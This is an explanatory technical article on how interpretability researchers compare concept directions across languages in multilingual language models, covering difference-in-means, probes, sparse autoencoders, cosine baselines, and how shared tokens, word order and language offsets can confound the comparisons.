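# Surface confounds in cross-lingual comparisons of concept directions

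## What is a concept direction, and how is it compared across languages?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which texts with a concept, such as negation, sentiment, honesty or harmfulness, differ from texts without it. Researchers who study multilingual models compute this direction separately in several languages and then measure how similar the results are. When the similarity is high, they often conclude that the model has one language-general direction for the concept. This matters in practice because a monitor for harmful requests built from English data will work in Spanish only if something like that conclusion is true. But the similarity score also depends on surface features that aren't part of the concept, including names, spellings and pieces of words that the languages share, and differences in word order or script.

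### From text to activations

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many of these are subword tokens, pieces shorter than a word that the model processes as single units. For example, the tokenizer of the Qwen3 models splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence" (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*). The same vocabulary serves every language, but not equally well. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that, for a list of about seventy mostly everyday words, Llama-3.1-70B used an average of 1.39 tokens per word in English and a little over two in French, German and Dutch.

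The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In this literature, an activation usually means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. In Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, the smallest model has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation, and the largest has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

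A ten-token sentence therefore yields hundreds of activations, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Li and colleagues use the last token, reasoning that its activations contain information from all the earlier text. Others average over all the tokens or use the word that the concept acts on.

### Two ways to obtain a direction

Both common methods start from a contrastive dataset, which contains two classes of text meant to differ only in the concept under study. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built one for negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Each item pairs a sentence such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" with the same sentence without "not". They computed each direction from 150 pairs per language.

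Difference in means is the simpler method. Take the average activation of the texts with the concept and subtract the average activation of the texts without it:

$$d_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x_j^{-})$$

Here $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ are the texts in language $L$ with and without the concept, and $h(x)$ is the activation of text $x$ at the chosen layer and token. Whatever the two classes have in common cancels, leaving every average difference between them, including differences unrelated to the concept. The choice of the opposite class matters as much as the choice of the concept, because contrasting the same concept with a different opposite may give a different direction. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Stories to Features*, where they compute directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites from two million synthetic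 stories.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activations, usually by logistic regression. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to bring the output close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the other. The weight vector $w$ is the concept direction. A probe can use any feature that separates the classes, so unintended differences between them can affect its direction, just as they can with difference in means.

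### Sparse autoencoder features

A concept direction is a single vector, and several things may be mixed up in it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to take activations apart. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Each $d_f$ is an SAE feature, and the nonnegative weight $a_f$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps nearly all the weights at zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that only hundreds of features are active at a time, out of dictionaries of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognizable thing, and they can check by looking at the texts that activate it most.

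This is why some studies compare sets of active features, which requires no contrastive dataset and lets researchers look up which features two languages share. Researchers disagree about whether the dictionaries recover what the model actually uses. Scherbakov and colleagues cite several results in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods, and chose difference in means for that reason. But Nguyen and colleagues found one feature in Gemma-3-4B that could add or remove negation in at least 91% of test sentences in each of their four languages.

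### Four comparisons between languages

The most direct comparison is the cosine similarity of two directions, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, and it ignores their lengths. Researchers usually take a high cosine to mean that the model represents the concept in the same way in both languages. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the cosine between unrelated vectors is very close to 0. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, the cosine between random vectors and the negation directions never exceeded 0.06 in absolute value, while the cosines between negation directions of different languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. Schut and colleagues report cosines of about 0.8 between topic directions in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin.

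Those values are far from chance, but their distance from 1 is harder to interpret because a direction is an estimate, and a small dataset gives a noisy one. Scherbakov and colleagues computed the same concept's direction twice, from separate stories. The cosine between the two versions was 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories per class and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. If two English samples had a cosine no higher than 0.45, a cosine of 0.45 between English and Spanish would not be evidence that the languages differ.

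Probe transfer is a looser comparison. A probe is trained in one language and tested on whether it still classifies texts correctly in another. Good accuracy is usually taken as evidence that the model stores the information in a common format. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) applies the method to subject-verb agreement in seventeen languages and finds that transfer gets worse as the languages become less similar in structure (a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs). Part of that correlation comes from four probes that did not perform above chance, and without them it shrinks to −0.47. Failed probes are also a concern when comparing probe vectors by cosine, because the weight vector of a probe that does not work is not a concept direction. Li and colleagues found low similarity between English and languages such as Tamil and Telugu, but on one of their two datasets the same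 model's Tamil and Telugu probes got only 40% and 43% right on a two-way choice.

Transfer can also be nearly perfect when the directions plainly differ, because many different directions can separate two well-separated classes. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from one text generator's stories and tested them on another's. Transfer is usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it. The AUROC was at least 0.993, although the two generators' directions had a cosine of about 0.87.

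Steering is the only one of the four comparisons that intervenes on the model. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, $h' = h + \alpha d$, and looks for a change in the output. To test a direction across languages, the researcher takes $d$ from one language and applies it to text in another. If this changes the output as intended, researchers usually treat it as evidence that the model uses the direction in both languages, whereas a probe might have found only a correlate. In translation tests on six models, Nguyen and colleagues' English direction inserted negation in 48 to 100% of cases and removed it in 77 to 99%, depending on model and language. Random vectors of the same length never inserted it and removed it in at most 8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the languages share some machinery, but it is less clear what kind.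 Schut and colleagues found that English directions steered other languages better than those languages' own directions did, and concluded that the models work in a space close to English rather than a neutral one.

Overlap of active features is usually measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A high value is supposed to mean that the same internal components respond to the same content. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared English sentences with their Russian paraphrases and found a mean overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text had fifteen active features, paraphrases would share eight or nine and unrelated sentences three or four. The unrelated pairs provide the baseline needed to judge whether 0.39 is high.

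The choice of features for the sets also matters. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, which covers the sentence's whole content rather than a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares the twenty features most useful for a classification task in each language, and their overlap is often only 0.06 to 0.26. A feature that appears in several languages does not necessarily serve the same function in all of them. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 translation-related features recurred across four settings in each of two models, but in each model only one of the 22 improved translation across most of the language combinations.

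### One small dataset, from texts to a cosine

For example, one English pair is "Ana is not in Madrid." and "Ana is in Madrid.", and another is "The museum is not open." and "The museum is open." In Spanish, the first pair is "Ana no está en Madrid." and "Ana está en Madrid.", and the second is "El museo no está abierto." and "El museo está abierto."

The English and Spanish sentences already share some surface form. Both sets mention Ana and Madrid, and "museum" and "museo" are cognates, words with a common origin and similar spelling. The Spanish sentences are also translations, so they have the same topics as the English ones and perhaps similar phrasing.

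Next, the tokenizer splits each sentence into tokens. "Ana", "Madrid" and the full stop may well be the same tokens in both languages, in which case the model starts from identical vectors for them. Spanish "no" is spelled like English "no", which is close in meaning to "not". "Abierto" may need more tokens than "open", which would make the two languages' representations less similar.

The next choice is where to read the activation, and a poor choice can hide a shared concept completely. Suppose we read it at the verb, "is" or "está". The models in question compute each activation only from that token and earlier ones. English "not" comes after "is", so the negated and affirmative sentences are identical up to the verb, their activations there are the same, and the English direction is exactly zero. Spanish "no" comes before "está", so the Spanish direction is not zero. The comparison would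 fail because of word order alone. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the activation at the negated word ("finish" in the example above) or at the end of the sentence.

Reading at the full stop solves that problem but introduces another, because the negated sentence is one word longer in both languages. If the activations carry any information about position in the text, the two directions will share a component that reflects this extra length. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, considered whether features of this kind might explain why English and French texts share active features, but their tests favored a richer shared representation later in a text.

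Now average and subtract. Real activations have thousands of coordinates; with three, and invented numbers, it might go like this:

| | Negated mean | Affirmative mean | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Spanish | (5, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 1) |

The dot product of the two directions is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 4, and each has length √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. All of the agreement comes from the first coordinate. The cosine would be the same whether that coordinate stood for negation or sentence length, but only negation would mean that the model has a shared concept.

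A single coordinate can also dominate the cosine in real models. Nguyen and colleagues first got a mean cosine of 0.96 between languages in Gemma-3-4B, but one coordinate accounted for at least 85% of the squared length of every direction. When they set that coordinate to zero, the mean cosine dropped to 0.64 and steering worked as well as before, so the coordinate had raised the similarity without contributing to negation.

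### Surface confounds and real differences of meaning

A surface confound is a property of a text's form, such as its tokens, spelling, script or wording, that raises or lowers measured similarity between languages independently of the concept. The shared name Madrid and the placement of "not" after the verb could both be surface confounds, and they can change the measured similarity in opposite directions.

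Confounds are hard to isolate because they occur together. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (Peng and Søgaard, 2024) tried to use activations to match nouns in six languages to their English equivalents. Matching generally worked best for French and Romanian and worst for Japanese and Thai. But Japanese and Thai differ from English in script, ancestry and grammar, and models have probably been trained on less text in them than in French. The ranking alone doesn't show which of these factors is responsible, or whether the model's concepts really are further apart.

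Some differences between concept directions reflect differences in meaning and are not artifacts. Spanish "dedo" covers both fingers and toes, so its direction should differ somewhat from the one for English "finger". Negation can also differ in meaning across languages. Vietnamese uses "không" for plain negation and "chưa" for "not yet". Nguyen and colleagues allowed only "không" in their data. If they had included both, the Vietnamese direction would have carried some meaning that English "not" lacks. A working test for whether a difference is one of meaning is whether it would remain after a change of form. The difference between "dedo" and "finger" passes, because "dedo" would still cover toes if it were written in another alphabet.

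Telling the two apart from measurements is harder. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) uses the internal vectors of two multilingual models to compare how 196 meanings relate to one another in 81 languages. It finds that social and cultural meanings correspond more closely across languages than meanings to do with nature and motion. Since the vectors come from the models, some of that pattern may be due to how the models process each language rather than to what speakers mean. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) addresses this problem for Wikipedia. It first measures the distance between two language editions on about thirty concepts with little cultural content, where the editions should differ little. This distance serves as a floor, which ranges from 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese. The paper treats only distance above the floor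 as a real difference in how two editions describe a concept.

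## How can two directions look alike when the concept is not shared?

A high cosine between two languages' directions can come from anything that separates the two classes of text in the same way in both languages, such as a name that occurs mostly in one class. Whether shared surface form has this effect depends on how it is distributed between the classes. This dependence is easiest to see at the model's input, where the calculation is exact.

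### Which shared tokens affect a direction

The model starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding. Suppose a researcher represents each text by the average of its token embeddings. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let $f_t^{+}$ and $f_t^{-}$ be the token's average share of the text in the classes with and without the concept. The difference in means is then

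$$d_L = \sum_t \left(f_t^{+} - f_t^{-}\right) e_t$$

A token contributes in proportion to the difference between its frequencies in the two sets of texts, however common it is overall. If "Netflix" makes up 2% of the tokens in both positive and negative film reviews, it adds nothing to the sentiment direction. If it makes up 1% of the tokens in positive reviews and 3% in negative ones, it adds −0.02 times its embedding. When the Spanish reviews have the same imbalance, the English and Spanish directions both include this vector, whether or not the model has a shared concept of sentiment. If "Netflix" is instead more frequent in the positive Spanish reviews, it lowers the cosine between the two directions.

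Researchers pair their texts partly to prevent such imbalances, but pairing doesn't remove them completely. "Ana is not in Madrid." and "Ana is in Madrid." contain the same names, but the negated sentence is longer. If each word and the full stop is one token, the share of "Ana" falls from 1/5 to 1/6. When the embeddings in each sentence are averaged, the English direction is therefore 1/6 of the embedding of "not" minus 1/30 of each of the other five embeddings. The Spanish direction has the same form, with "no" in place of "not". If different tokens have orthogonal embeddings of equal length, "not" and "no" have nothing in common, but the two directions still have a cosine of 0.1 because both subtract a little of "Ana", "Madrid" and the full stop. Adding the embeddings instead of averaging them would make the cosine 0.

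### What later layers change

The formula assumes that a token contributes the same vector in every text, which is true only at the input. In later layers, the vector at "Madrid" also contains information from the words before it, including "not", so it can differ between the two classes even though "Madrid" is equally frequent in both. The layers are also nonlinear, so the effect of two tokens together is not the sum of their separate effects.

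As a result, a direction made from embeddings can be a poor substitute for one made from later activations. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) built directions that push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". One version subtracted the words' input embeddings. The other was the difference between mean activations for clue lists that suggest each word without naming it. The researchers added both at the same length and at the same middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In sentences that suited the target word, the embedding version scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the other scored 1.28.

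Form may still be present in the middle layers, however. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes to identify a word from its activation, counting "walk" and "walked" as one word. Accuracy declined with depth in all six of their languages. It fell from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish, but in Russian and Chinese it was still 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers.

Similarity can also depend on wording in layers where probes have trouble identifying the tokens. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that had similar wording but a different meaning. Shared wording made sentences with different meanings look alike at every depth, most often in the middle layers, where probes also had the most difficulty identifying the tokens. These were English sentences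 with much of their wording in common, so the effect is probably weaker between languages that share only some names and word pieces. Still, a failed token probe does not rule out an influence of surface form.

Deleting the shared tokens' embeddings from the activations is not enough to remove the tokens' influence. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that the last token's identity contributes to similarity in early layers, and notes that projecting out its embedding removes only one linear direction. Information about the token can remain in other directions.

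### One cosine, opposite conclusions

Since the exact formula no longer applies in later layers, a simpler model is useful there. Write each language's direction as the sum of three parts:

$$d_L = c_L + k\,s + m\,u_L$$

Here $c_L$ is the concept as the model represents it in language $L$, $s$ is a surface part that both languages share, and $u_L$ is a surface part that only language $L$ has. All of these vectors have length 1. The surface parts are orthogonal to the concept parts and to one another, so $k$ and $m$ set how large they are. The cosine between languages $A$ and $B$ is then

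$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \frac{c_A \cdot c_B + k^2}{1 + k^2 + m^2}$$

Suppose the model has two unrelated concepts, so that $c_A \cdot c_B = 0$, and there is no language-specific surface part. The cosine is then $k^2/(1+k^2)$, where $k$ is the length of the shared surface part relative to the concept part. This is 0.5 when $k = 1$ and 0.8 when $k = 2$. If the concept is instead fully shared and there is no shared surface part, the cosine is $1/(1+m^2)$, where $m$ is the length of the language-specific surface part relative to the concept part. This is also 0.5 when $m = 1$.

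| Concept parts | Shared surface part, k | Language-specific surface part, m | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Identical | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Identical | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Identical | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The same cosine can therefore be consistent with opposite conclusions. After Nguyen and colleagues set the dominant coordinate to zero, the mean cosine between negation directions in Gemma-3-4B was 0.64. This value could come from four unrelated concepts of negation and a shared surface part with $k$ = 1.33, or from a single concept and language-specific surface parts with $m$ = 0.75. Their steering results, rather than the cosine, make the first explanation unlikely.

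Both kinds of surface part occur in real data. In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) fitted directions for emotional qualities of words in Polish, English and French, using word embeddings that others had aligned across the languages. They then subtracted one language's direction from another's and examined the words closest to the difference. Some groups of words suggested real differences in meaning. Others consisted of Polish towns, North American counties or Québécois surnames. These have no obvious connection to emotion, and the researchers attribute them to the texts the embeddings were trained on.

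### Is the cosine above chance?

Cosines between concept directions vary much more than cosines between random directions, which are the usual chance baseline. In a space with $D$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.014 for the 5,376 dimensions of Gemma3-27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes vectors for 500 concepts in that model and reports pairwise cosines with a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. If these cosines are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of concepts in six has a cosine above 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 between English and Spanish negation would then be far above the random baseline but no higher than the cosine between many pairs of different concepts in one language.

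Two directions can look alike without a shared concept because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions carry a substantial part of the variation. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, measured it for a set of questions and got 26.26 in English and 15.93 in Khmer, in a model with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors with the same uneven spread has a typical size of 1 divided by the square root of this ratio, which is 0.20 for English and 0.25 for Khmer. If the spread were even, it would be less than 0.02.

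Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline because it uses the real activations. The researcher assigns the texts to the two classes at random, recomputes both languages' directions and their cosine, and repeats this many times to get a distribution called the permutation null. *ParaGeo* (2026), a study of tone of voice and similar features of speech, found a mean cosine of only 0.285, but 1,000 shuffles gave an average of 0.017, with 95% of the values below 0.031. Sikora and colleagues shuffled the emotion ratings among the words in each language, and every observed cosine between languages was significantly higher than the shuffled ones.

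With parallel data, the similarity between directions computed from shuffled labels also depends on whether both languages get the same shuffle. If each language gets its own shuffle, the expected cosine is close to 0. If both get the same shuffle, a name that ends up mostly in one class in English also does in Spanish, so the directions can be quite similar. Comparing the two versions shows how much similarity comes from having the same texts in both languages.

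Neither version detects a surface confound that is correlated with the labels. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the concept, but also their link to "Netflix" and anything else more frequent in one class. In the model above, two unrelated concepts with $k$ = 2 would have a cosine of 0.8, which would far exceed the permutation null. Passing this test therefore means that the languages share something related to the labels, which could be the concept or a surface feature.

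### When all activations point the same way

Raw activations also need correcting because in many models they all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. If any two words had an average cosine of 0.99, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) explains, a word whose own occurrences had an average cosine of 0.95 would be less similar to itself than to a random word. The paper therefore subtracts the average cosine of random words from its similarity scores. Much of this effect comes from a few coordinates with very large values, which *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls "rogue" dimensions. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

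Comparisons of raw activations, such as those of a sentence and its translation, need the random-word baseline because every activation contains a common vector. That vector cancels in a difference in means, so comparisons of concept directions don't need the baseline. Rogue dimensions are a problem for both kinds of comparison. If a coordinate with a value of about 8,000 differs by 1% between the classes, the direction has a value of about 80 in that coordinate, twice the largest value in all of Llama-3-8B's activations. The dominant coordinate in Gemma-3-4B's negation directions is an example.

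Subtracting the average activation does not solve that problem, although it can appear to. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that centring brings the average cosine of random pairs to about 0, however unevenly the variation is spread over the dimensions. When the variation is uneven, some pairs still have large positive cosines and others large negative ones. The cosines for the 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B fit this pattern, with a mean near 0 and a wide spread.

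### How high could the cosine be?

Directions are noisy estimates, so the cosine between two languages' directions has a ceiling below 1 even when the languages fully share the concept. Researchers usually estimate this ceiling with split-half agreement, the cosine between directions computed from two halves of one language's data.

The ceiling depends on how far apart the classes are. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the true class means, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations within each class (summed over all coordinates), and $n$ the number of texts per class in each half. The estimated direction is the true one plus noise, and the noise has an average squared length of $2\sigma^2/n$. The noise in the two halves is independent and nearly orthogonal, so it lengthens both vectors without adding to their dot product:

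$$\text{agreement} \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 2\sigma^2/n} = \frac{n}{n+q}, \qquad q = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Noise therefore has the same effect as the language-specific part $m$. Doubling the distance between the classes relative to the noise cuts $q$ to a quarter, which helps as much as collecting four times as many texts. The formula fits the results of Scherbakov and colleagues well. The agreement they measured with eight stories per class implies a $q$ between 9 and 12.5, which predicts the agreement of 0.91 to 0.93 they observed with 128 stories per class.

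*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found the same pattern in 36 datasets about the behavior of AI assistants. For most datasets, directions from 100 pairs of activations had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from all 500. The 100 pairs were among the 500, so separate samples would have agreed somewhat less. Directions stabilized faster in datasets where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar ways. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), found that these differences were more consistent in datasets with greater class separation. It measured separation by $d'$, the distance between the class means along the direction divided by the standard deviation within the classes.

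If the two languages have different ceilings, the highest expected cosine between them is the square root of their product. With an agreement of 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Khmer, the highest expected cosine is 0.67. Weak separation in Khmer would make a fully shared concept look only partly shared.

High agreement between directions computed from random halves of the data does not show what those directions represent. A token that occurs in every text of one class and none of the other increases the distance between the classes, which raises the agreement. The halves also share a template. Braun and colleagues got cosines above 0.99 between repeated samples of 200 to 500 items with the same type of prompt. When they varied the type of prompt, for example by adding instructions or worked examples, the cosines for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, even though the language and the questions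 were unchanged. A cosine of 0.7 between English and Spanish is low compared with 0.99, but not compared with that range.

It is therefore better to split the data by whatever the two sides should not share, such as speakers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) did this for emotions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. Two anger directions from separate groups of speakers had a cosine of only 0.65, so the anger and surprise directions, with a cosine of 0.60 across groups, are almost as similar as they could be. The cosines between different emotions were higher when all the directions came from the same ten speakers, and Kuli attributes about a third of that similarity to the shared voices. Some of it may also come from the neutral recordings, which Kuli subtracted from every emotion.

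Translated datasets have the same problem, except that the languages share stories rather than speakers. If the Spanish texts are translations of eight English stories, both directions reflect the characters and places in those stories. The cosine between the English and Spanish directions could then be higher than the cosine between directions from two different sets of English stories, which the concept alone could not explain. Comparing half of the English stories with translations of the other half removes this effect.

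### What subtracting each language's mean fixes

Activations in different languages also differ by an offset that depends little on the particular text. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) defines a language's offset as its mean activation minus the average of all the languages' means, computed on parallel texts so that the content is the same. The paper uses these offsets to keep a model answering in the right language. Other researchers subtract them, or the full language means, to try to make languages more comparable.

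For a difference in means this changes nothing. If every activation in language $L$ contains the same offset $r_L$, both class means contain it, and it cancels:

$$(r_L + \bar g^{+}) - (r_L + \bar g^{-}) = \bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}$$

Here $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the class means without the offset. Centring therefore can't remove $k$ or $m$, which are differences between the classes. It also doesn't remove an offset that differs between the classes, which can arise, for example, when translation changes harmful texts more than harmless ones.

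An offset between languages does affect a probe, because the probe's threshold is fixed in the training language. Suppose English texts with the concept score +1 on average and those without it score −1, so the probe puts its threshold at 0. If the offset between English and Khmer adds 1.5 to every score, the Khmer averages are 2.5 and 0.5. The probe then labels nearly every Khmer text as having the concept and gets about half of them right, although the classes are as far apart as in English and in the same order. Subtracting each language's mean corrects this if both datasets have the same balance of classes. Otherwise the means also differ in how much of the concept they contain, and centring shifts the scores by that difference.

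Xiao and colleagues measured this effect with probes for what they call knowledge boundaries. One task was to tell from a model's activations whether a question has a false premise, as in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" They trained a probe in one language, tested it in another, and then moved the test language's activations so that their mean matched that of the training language. For English, Thai and Chinese the accuracies were as follows:

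| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.10% | 66.25% | 85.25% | 86.03% |
| Means from parallel questions | 75.57% | 78.90% | 86.53% | 86.48% |
| Means from other, non-parallel questions | 71.98% | 77.85% | 86.00% | 86.56% |

Much of the failure at layer 4, where accuracy was 53%, came from the offset between the languages, so the low score doesn't show that they have almost nothing in common there. By layer 17 there was little left to correct. Means from unrelated questions corrected the offset nearly as well, so it belongs mostly to the language and not to the dataset. This is good evidence that a surface difference can hide a direction that transfers, but weaker evidence that the direction represents the falsity of a premise, because the correction would not remove the effect of a name that occurs more often in questions with false premises.

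Accuracy was still lower than for probes trained and tested in the same language. Xiao and colleagues closed most of this gap with a linear map fitted to turn the activations of one language's questions into those of their translations. But such a map can rotate and stretch the space, so it can line up directions that did not match before. Its success shows that the languages' activations correspond in a regular way, but not how similar the original directions were.

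### Random subspaces are a weak control

Some researchers remove a set of directions along which languages differ, called a language subspace. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested what such subspaces contain. Using mathematics problems in eleven languages, they computed how the activation changes when the same problem appears in another language. In Qwen2.5-7B, a subspace of 100 directions fitted to these changes captured 74.0% of their squared length on new problems. A random subspace of the same size captured 2.8%, which is its share of the model's 3,584 dimensions.

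Besides the random subspace, Punglia and colleagues tested a stricter control, made up of the directions along which activations vary most, chosen without any information about language. With ten directions each, this control captured 26.5% of the change in one model and 34.6% in another, while a subspace built from the languages' means captured 24.0% and 32.8%. A subspace can therefore beat a random one just because it contains high-variance directions.

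Removing the subspaces gave a similar result. Before removal, a probe identified the language of every problem correctly. Removing the ten directions based on language means lowered its accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three of the four models, compared with about 9% for shuffled labels. Removing ten random directions left it at 100%, but removing the ten high-variance directions lowered it to between 19% and 36% in the same three models.

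The version of the intervention that raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics the most, from 62.80% to 65.75%, also reduced the share of answers in the language of the problem from 99.82% to 80.58%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.62% to 53.82%.

Removing a language subspace left most of the information about language in the activations. When Punglia and colleagues trained new probes on the edited activations, accuracy was above 99.7% in every condition they tested. Surface form may therefore still contribute to the similarity between concept directions after a researcher removes a language subspace.

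## Do shared subword tokens align meanings or only word forms?

English and Spanish texts share thousands of subword tokens, which can make concept directions similar in two ways. During training, a shared token receives updates from both languages, which may lead the model to build common representations for other words too. In that case, the similarity inside the model is real, and the shared tokens helped cause it. During testing, a shared token such as "Madrid" has the same input vector in both languages whatever the model has learned, so it can be a surface confound that raises measured similarity. To separate these two effects, researchers have trained small models with altered vocabularies.

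### A cause in training, a confound in testing

The effect at test time is easiest to see in a model that knows only one language, such as the English-only BERT tested in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019). BERT is an older kind of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The researchers trained it to recognize names in one language and tested it in another, for every pair of 16 languages. Its scores were lower for pairs that shared fewer subword tokens, and near zero for pairs in different scripts. The model had no multilingual representation, so this transfer came from tokens shared by the training and test texts.

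The effect of shared tokens during training is easiest to see in artificial languages. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained small models on records of Othello games, in which each "language" had its own tokens for the 64 possible moves. They trained a probe to recover the state of the board from activations in one language and tested it in another. With no shared tokens, the probe got 53% of the squares right in the simplest pair of languages. With one shared token it got 82%, and with two it got 97%, about as high as in the language it was trained on.

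In the most useful result, language A shared four tokens with language B and four others with language C, while B and C had none in common. Probes still transferred between B and C with 97% accuracy. The tokens each language shared with A in training had aligned B and C, so token overlap at test time could not explain their similarity.

In real models too, if a researcher chooses test texts without common tokens and two concept directions are still similar, identical input vectors are not the reason. Shared tokens may have helped produce the similarity during training, but the shared representation is still real. The model may not use it, however. When Hua and colleagues trained their aligned models further on one language, the models' predictions in the other did not improve.

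### Relabelling tokens without changing the text

In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on real languages. They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and trained four models per pair, 24 in all. Each model has 85 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and learned next-token prediction on 6.6 billion tokens of web text. The two languages' texts were translations of each other, shuffled so that the model did not see a text next to its translation.

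The four models of a pair differ only in which tokens the languages share. The researchers cut all the texts with one existing tokenizer and then changed the numbers that identify the tokens. If $N$ is the size of the vocabulary and $S$ is the set of tokens to be shared, token number $x$ becomes

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + N & \text{if the text is in the second language and } x \notin S \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

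For example, "pie" means a dish in English and "foot" in Spanish. If "pie" isn't in $S$, the Spanish "pie" gets a new token ID and therefore its own embedding. Token boundaries and each token's frequency within each language stay the same. Earlier experiments often changed these along with the overlap.

In the full-overlap setting, $S$ contains every token that occurs in both languages, and in the no-overlap setting it is empty. For the other two settings, the researchers ranked the shared tokens by how similar their meanings are in the two languages. They averaged each token's activations in XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, over 100 occurrences in each language, then compared the two averages by cosine similarity. The top half of the tokens forms the high-similarity setting and the bottom half the low-similarity setting. This measure of meaning relies on another model's activations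 rather than a dictionary, although the researchers chose the layer by how well it distinguished real Dutch–English cognates from other words.

They then took the 500 tokens at the top of the ranking and the 500 at the bottom, and computed the cosine between each token's average activation in English and in the other language, using the middle layer of their own models. The table compares the two groups using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between their average cosines divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive number means that tokens with similar meanings had higher cosines on average.

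| English with | Full overlap | High-similarity | Low-similarity | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| German | 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Turkish | 1.8 | 3.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 1.4 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| Arabic | 1.3 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Swahili | 1.7 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 0.7 |

The negative numbers matter most for comparing concept directions. In the four more distant language pairs, tokens with different meanings became more alike than tokens with similar meanings, just because the languages shared the tokens with different meanings and not the others. A researcher who saw only the cosines would have misjudged which tokens meant the same. With no overlap, the tokens with similar meanings were still somewhat closer in every pair (0.5 to 1.0), so the models had aligned meanings to some extent without shared tokens.

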